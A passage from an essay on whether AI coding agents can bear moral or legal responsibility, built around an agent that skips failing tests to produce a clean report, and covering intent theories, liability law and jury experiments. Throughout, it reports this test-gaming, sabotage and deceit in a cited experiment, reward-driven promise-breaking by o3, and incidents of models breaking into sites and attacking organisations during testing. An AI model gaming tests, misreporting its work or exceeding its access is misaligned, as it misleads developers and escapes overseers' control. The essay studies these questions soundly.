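Other philosophers hold that people are responsible only for what they control. Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy have defended a strict version, on which someone is to blame for an act only if they knew it was wrong and did it anyway, or if it resulted from an earlier act of that kind. A driver who kills someone while thinking about a meeting would be blameless unless she had at some point knowingly taken the risk of not paying attention. This version also excuses many other wrongs, including bigotry by people who sincerely believe they are right.

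John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require less. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, responsibility depends on the mechanism that actually produced the act, which must be the person's own and moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is moderately responsive if, when it operates, the person would recognise an intelligible range of reasons to do otherwise, some of them moral, and would act on such a reason in at least some circumstances. The mechanism need not involve reflection, so a habit can qualify. An epileptic seizure can't, because it doesn't respond to reasons.

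On the strict account, it would be very hard to blame a coding agent that writes nothing before it acts, because nobody could show that it judged the act wrong at the time. Models often disavow cheating when someone asks them afterwards, but that shows only what they judge when asked.

Fischer and Ravizza's condition is easier to test. An investigator could run the agent again and mention that the failing tests protect hospital records. If the agent still skips them, and no other moral reason changes what it does, Fischer and Ravizza would excuse it as they would a small child. Arpaly could blame the agent given the same results if it grasped the reason, because on her account ignoring a moral reason one grasps is blameworthy.

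On the whole-self view, the investigator would look for connections between skipping tests and the rest of the model's behavior. A tendency to cheat that comes with deceit and sabotage, as in Anthropic's experiment, is more integrated than an isolated habit. But we would have to decide whether the self is a persona, a thread or the model before blaming anything.

### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are never appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, however they behave. The argument has four premises:

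1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which an agent's actions express commitments that it can answer for.

2. An agent can make commitments of this kind only if it has intrinsic intentionality and is capable of self-attributed action.

3. Commitment-bearing agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.

4. Systems based on transformers lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.

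Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who does harm during a seizure. But there are cases in between. A father who forgets his baby in a hot car doesn't express any commitment by forgetting, yet many people would blame him.

In the second premise, a state has intrinsic intentionality if it means something to the system that has it. A thermometer reading of 22°C means something only to people who read it. An action is self-attributed if the agent takes it as its own. Huck is a difficult case for this premise because he regards his best act as a failure of nerve. Keshet could answer that Huck has the capacity to own his acts even though he misjudges this one. An interpretationist would reject the distinction between intrinsic and borrowed meaning. Keshet replies that the intentional stance only helps us predict a system, but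 this assumes what the interpretationist denies.

The third premise is mainly Keshet's definition of free will, under which a free act can have causes. Keshet adds that randomness would not make someone the author of an act.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Keshet is right that software isn't choosing when it picks each token partly at random from the network's scores, but the agent could still choose at another stage. If the software always took the highest-scoring token, the agent would still either skip the tests or repair the code, and which it did would depend on how the network computed the scores. In the Sokoban network, two routes compete inside the activations before any move. Keshet counts even an explicit search through alternatives as statistical selection, because the system doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. This requirement is close to Korsgaard's guidance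 condition, which leads to a regress when applied to people.

Keshet also describes models as trained only to predict the next token of human text, without sampling, but companies then train their agents by reinforcement learning on the agents' own outputs. Similarly, Keshet's argument that a model's words connect only to other words fits a plain chatbot better than an agent that runs a test and sees it fail.

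Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists also care about internal organisation. Compatibilists think that a caused act can be free if it responds to reasons. Keshet replies that models follow correlations instead. Whether models respond to reasons is partly an empirical question. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded, so it was responding to a consideration, though not a moral one.

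Keshet's best point is that a model may argue for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, and treat neither argument as binding. Williams's candidates for intentions in language models also did worst on commitment. This apparent lack of commitment is a better reason than sampling to doubt that today's models can be blamed, but it depends on how models behave, and future models may behave differently.

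### How the law grades mental states

Criminal law usually grades a harm by the state of mind of the person who caused it. The US Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, uses four grades. The table applies them to a human programmer who skips failing tests for a client.

| Grade | What it requires | The programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming at the result | Wants the client to think the program works |
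| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Only wants to go home, but is sure the client will be misled |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk | Realises the client may be misled and goes ahead |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never thinks about what the client will believe |

None of these grades requires deliberation, but all except negligence require the person to have had a certain state of mind. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that recklessness requires the person to be aware of the risk, while an external standard determines whether taking it was unacceptable.

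Deliberation matters most in the law of murder. Many US states reserve one form of first-degree murder for killers who premeditated, but courts disagree about how much thought premeditation takes. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 1963 that no time is too short to premeditate, whereas West Virginia's highest court required in 1995 some evidence of reflection between forming the intention and killing. The Model Penal Code doesn't use premeditation to grade murder, because its drafters thought that someone who kills on a whim can be worse than someone who kills after long anguish. Arpaly's account would also allow this.

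Habit doesn't excuse people the way sleep or a seizure can. The Model Penal Code requires a voluntary act, and excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. But it counts a movement as voluntary if it results from the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". The driver who turned into his old street therefore acted voluntarily, and if he had run a red light on the way, he couldn't have claimed that the act was involuntary. A prosecutor would still have to prove whatever state of mind the offence requires.

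### Defining and measuring intent in machines

Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that a machine can have intent without planning. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, which doesn't mention planning: someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

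The belief requirement is hard for the purest model-free systems to meet. A system that stores only a value for pressing a lever has no separate record that pressing brings food, so it would fail Heyes and Dickinson's test for a belief, and probably Duff's definition too. Ashton and Franklin's argument is more convincing for systems that learned by trial and error but also represent what their actions lead to.

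Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, offers a way to measure intent after an accident. An investigator takes the probability that the agent's way of choosing leads to the harmful outcome, and compares it with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable way of choosing would give:

agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (agent's − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Suppose the coding agent's way of choosing gives a 0.90 probability of a clean report, and the highest and lowest possible probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Its agency is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and its intention quotient is (0.90 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 0.94. Over a series of steps, the quotient is an average weighted by agency, so a step where the agent could not have affected the outcome has almost no influence on it.

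The investigator finds evidence of intent only if both agency and the quotient pass thresholds chosen in advance. If agency is high enough but the quotient is very low, that is evidence against intent. Cano Córdoba suggests setting stricter thresholds for criminal cases than for civil ones. If the result is unclear, the investigator varies the situation. In one example, a car hits a pedestrian on a wet road beside a parked truck that blocks the view, and the investigator works out what the car would have done on a dry road or with a clear view.

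The method doesn't require deliberation and would work on an agent that writes nothing. But it doesn't separate what an agent aims at from what it merely brings about. A patient on her way to the dentist would score highly for intending pain, and the coding agent would score about as highly for misleading the developer as for producing a clean report. To distinguish the agent's aim from a side effect, the investigator would have to include situations in which a clean report wouldn't mislead the developer, such as one where the developer is watching the edits.

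In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes measuring "functional intentionality" so that people can be held accountable for AI systems.

### Judging AI without intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose an approach that would avoid this measuring. They hold that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, and fear that companies could escape liability wherever the law requires intent. They would therefore presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. Courts already do something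 similar with companies and contracts, where they often can't find out what anyone was thinking.

Laws that depend on what a person actually thought often exist to protect freedom. People might stop criticising politicians if an innocent mistake could make them liable for defamation. A program has no such freedom to protect and won't censor itself out of fear. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, Ayres and Balkin would therefore ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing and testing it, as they would with a defective product. They would also expect a user to check the claim before publishing it.

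Ashton and Franklin object to relying only on negligence, because some acts are wrong only when done with a certain intent. Competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive rivals out of business, and fraud requires an intention to deceive. Ayres and Balkin can answer that courts would presume the intention. This presumption is crude, since it treats every foreseeable side effect as an aim. That seems tolerable when a company has to pay damages, but it would be much harder to accept as a reason for sending someone to prison.

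Requiring harm to be foreseeable could also create a loophole. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law on human agents as a guide to the liability of those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doubts whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the option of designing agents to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. This doesn't entirely remove the need to consider mental states, because skipping a test is lawful for a human who isn't trying to deceive anyone.

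### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Their makers can't fully predict or control what they will do, so blaming the makers would be unfair, but blaming the machines makes no sense. An agent that acts without deliberating seems to widen the gap, since the harm can't even be traced to a decision in the machine.

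One reply is that people are responsible for releasing or using something they can't predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, and is to blame for that reason. This reply is convincing when the danger was known, but less so when careful testing would have missed the harm. In that case there may be no one to blame, but the victim can still be compensated, because compensation doesn't require blame.

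Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, assigns responsibility by position in a chain. Under his "Downstream Principle", whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it because they are free to refuse it. The model only returns text, the software around it carries that text out, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. This gives a clear answer, but the freedom to refuse can exist only in name. In Codex's loop, as Bolin describes it, the harness routinely executes tool calls. The developer, who receives the finished work, may also know much less about the agent's habits than the company that trained it. Madeleine Elish describes the opposite danger to the responsibility gap, a "moral crumple zone" in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

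Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for there to be someone to sue. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personhood, but always with human officeholders whom courts could find, question and replace. AI agents can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge.

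*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal form, the A-corp, partly to help identify AI agents. It answers the objection that penalties can't influence something without desires by arguing that agents need goals only in a "purely behaviorist sense". Goals in that sense may be enough, but acting from habit doesn't count as having them. A penalty works by changing what an outcome is worth, as an experimenter does in a devaluation test. An agent that fails the test, by acting as before even though it understands the change, would probably ignore a fine as well.

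### Current rules

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the fault.

The European Union's revised product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a victim must show that a defect caused the damage but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for professional purposes. The customer with the wiped records could therefore claim for family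 photographs but not for business accounts. The claim would normally be against the program's developer.

The European Commission may soon apply different rules, those of the EU's AI Act, which let it fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

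The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If so, the companies would be at fault for inadequate precautions, and the Commission wouldn't need to establish what the agents were trying to do.

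### How people assign cause and blame

Juries and voters will bring their own intuitions to such cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. In each, people read a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to hacking bank accounts, then rated everyone involved from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story.

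| Version | Cause (user / AI) | Blame (user / AI) |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, but whether it also chose the end made little difference. When the researchers swapped the roles, with an AI asking for money and a human choosing to hack, the human's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

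Adding the company that developed the AI to the story lowered people's ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI almost unchanged. Participants also saw the company as a major cause, whether it had ignored worrying test results or never run the tests. In the last experiment, the story split the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out the model's instructions. When the AI had chosen the hacking, this split reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. A lawyer who describes a coding agent as a model plus a harness may therefore unintentionally reduce the user's blame.

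These experiments don't show how much people care about deliberation, because none of the stories were about an agent that acted from habit or without reasoning. The stories explicitly described what the AI had decided, and one described how it reasoned its way towards seeking power.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame people assign to an AI system when the law doesn't allow it to be blamed. They asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases, including one in which an AI system deleted important business data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system isn't a legal person, they divided the fault again between the other three.

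Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks, 69 gave the AI some fault in at least one case. How strongly they believed that everyday AI systems have minds made little difference. The table shows how one participant reassigned the AI's share of the fault, and two answers that might seem natural.

| Party | First answer | Company takes the AI's share | Others share it in proportion | Second answer |
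|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 55% | 47% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – | – |

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share of the blame. In 26 verdicts, one or both took on more of it than a proportional division would have given them. If compensation falls in proportion to the victim's own fault, the participant in the table would award the victim 75,000 dollars for a loss of 100,000, instead of the 90,000 due if the company had taken the AI's share.

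Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies and users who don't take reasonable care with generative AI should be jointly liable, so that a victim can collect the whole award from either. Their participants rarely changed their verdicts after learning about rules of this kind. The proposal would help a victim when blame has shifted to a user who can't pay, but not when it has shifted to the victim.

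### The coding agent under each criterion

An interpretationist who decides that the coding agent wanted a clean report can treat misleading the developer as a side effect, as long as attributing a desire to mislead adds nothing to the explanation of what the agent did. If the agent also believed the developer would be misled, it would be more like the programmer who only wants to go home than the one who wants to deceive.

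A behavioural criterion could support a finding of intent, much as Cano Córdoba's method does. If the tests showed a habit instead, there would be no purpose to assess. Under the mechanistic criterion, the strongest evidence of intent would be an internal state that represented a developer being deceived and caused the edit.

Having a goal isn't enough to deserve blame on any of these criteria. A rat that presses a lever for food has a goal, but nobody blames it. Whether a model has a goal matters more for judging the responsibility of the humans involved. An AI company that learns its model pursues clean reports can foresee that the model will find other ways to produce them, so it should test for and warn about shortcuts not yet seen. If the company finds only a habit of adding skip markers, it can foresee less.

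Other duties don't depend on the answer. Ayres and Balkin would require designers to test their systems, update them as problems emerge, add safeguards and warn users, and they hold that a warning doesn't excuse careless design. They also argue that using an AI agent in place of a person shouldn't reduce the care anyone owes. A company that runs agents should therefore limit what they can change and keep records of what they did, as it would for a new employee with access to customers' data. The developer should have read the test output, which listed three skipped tests, before releasing the program.
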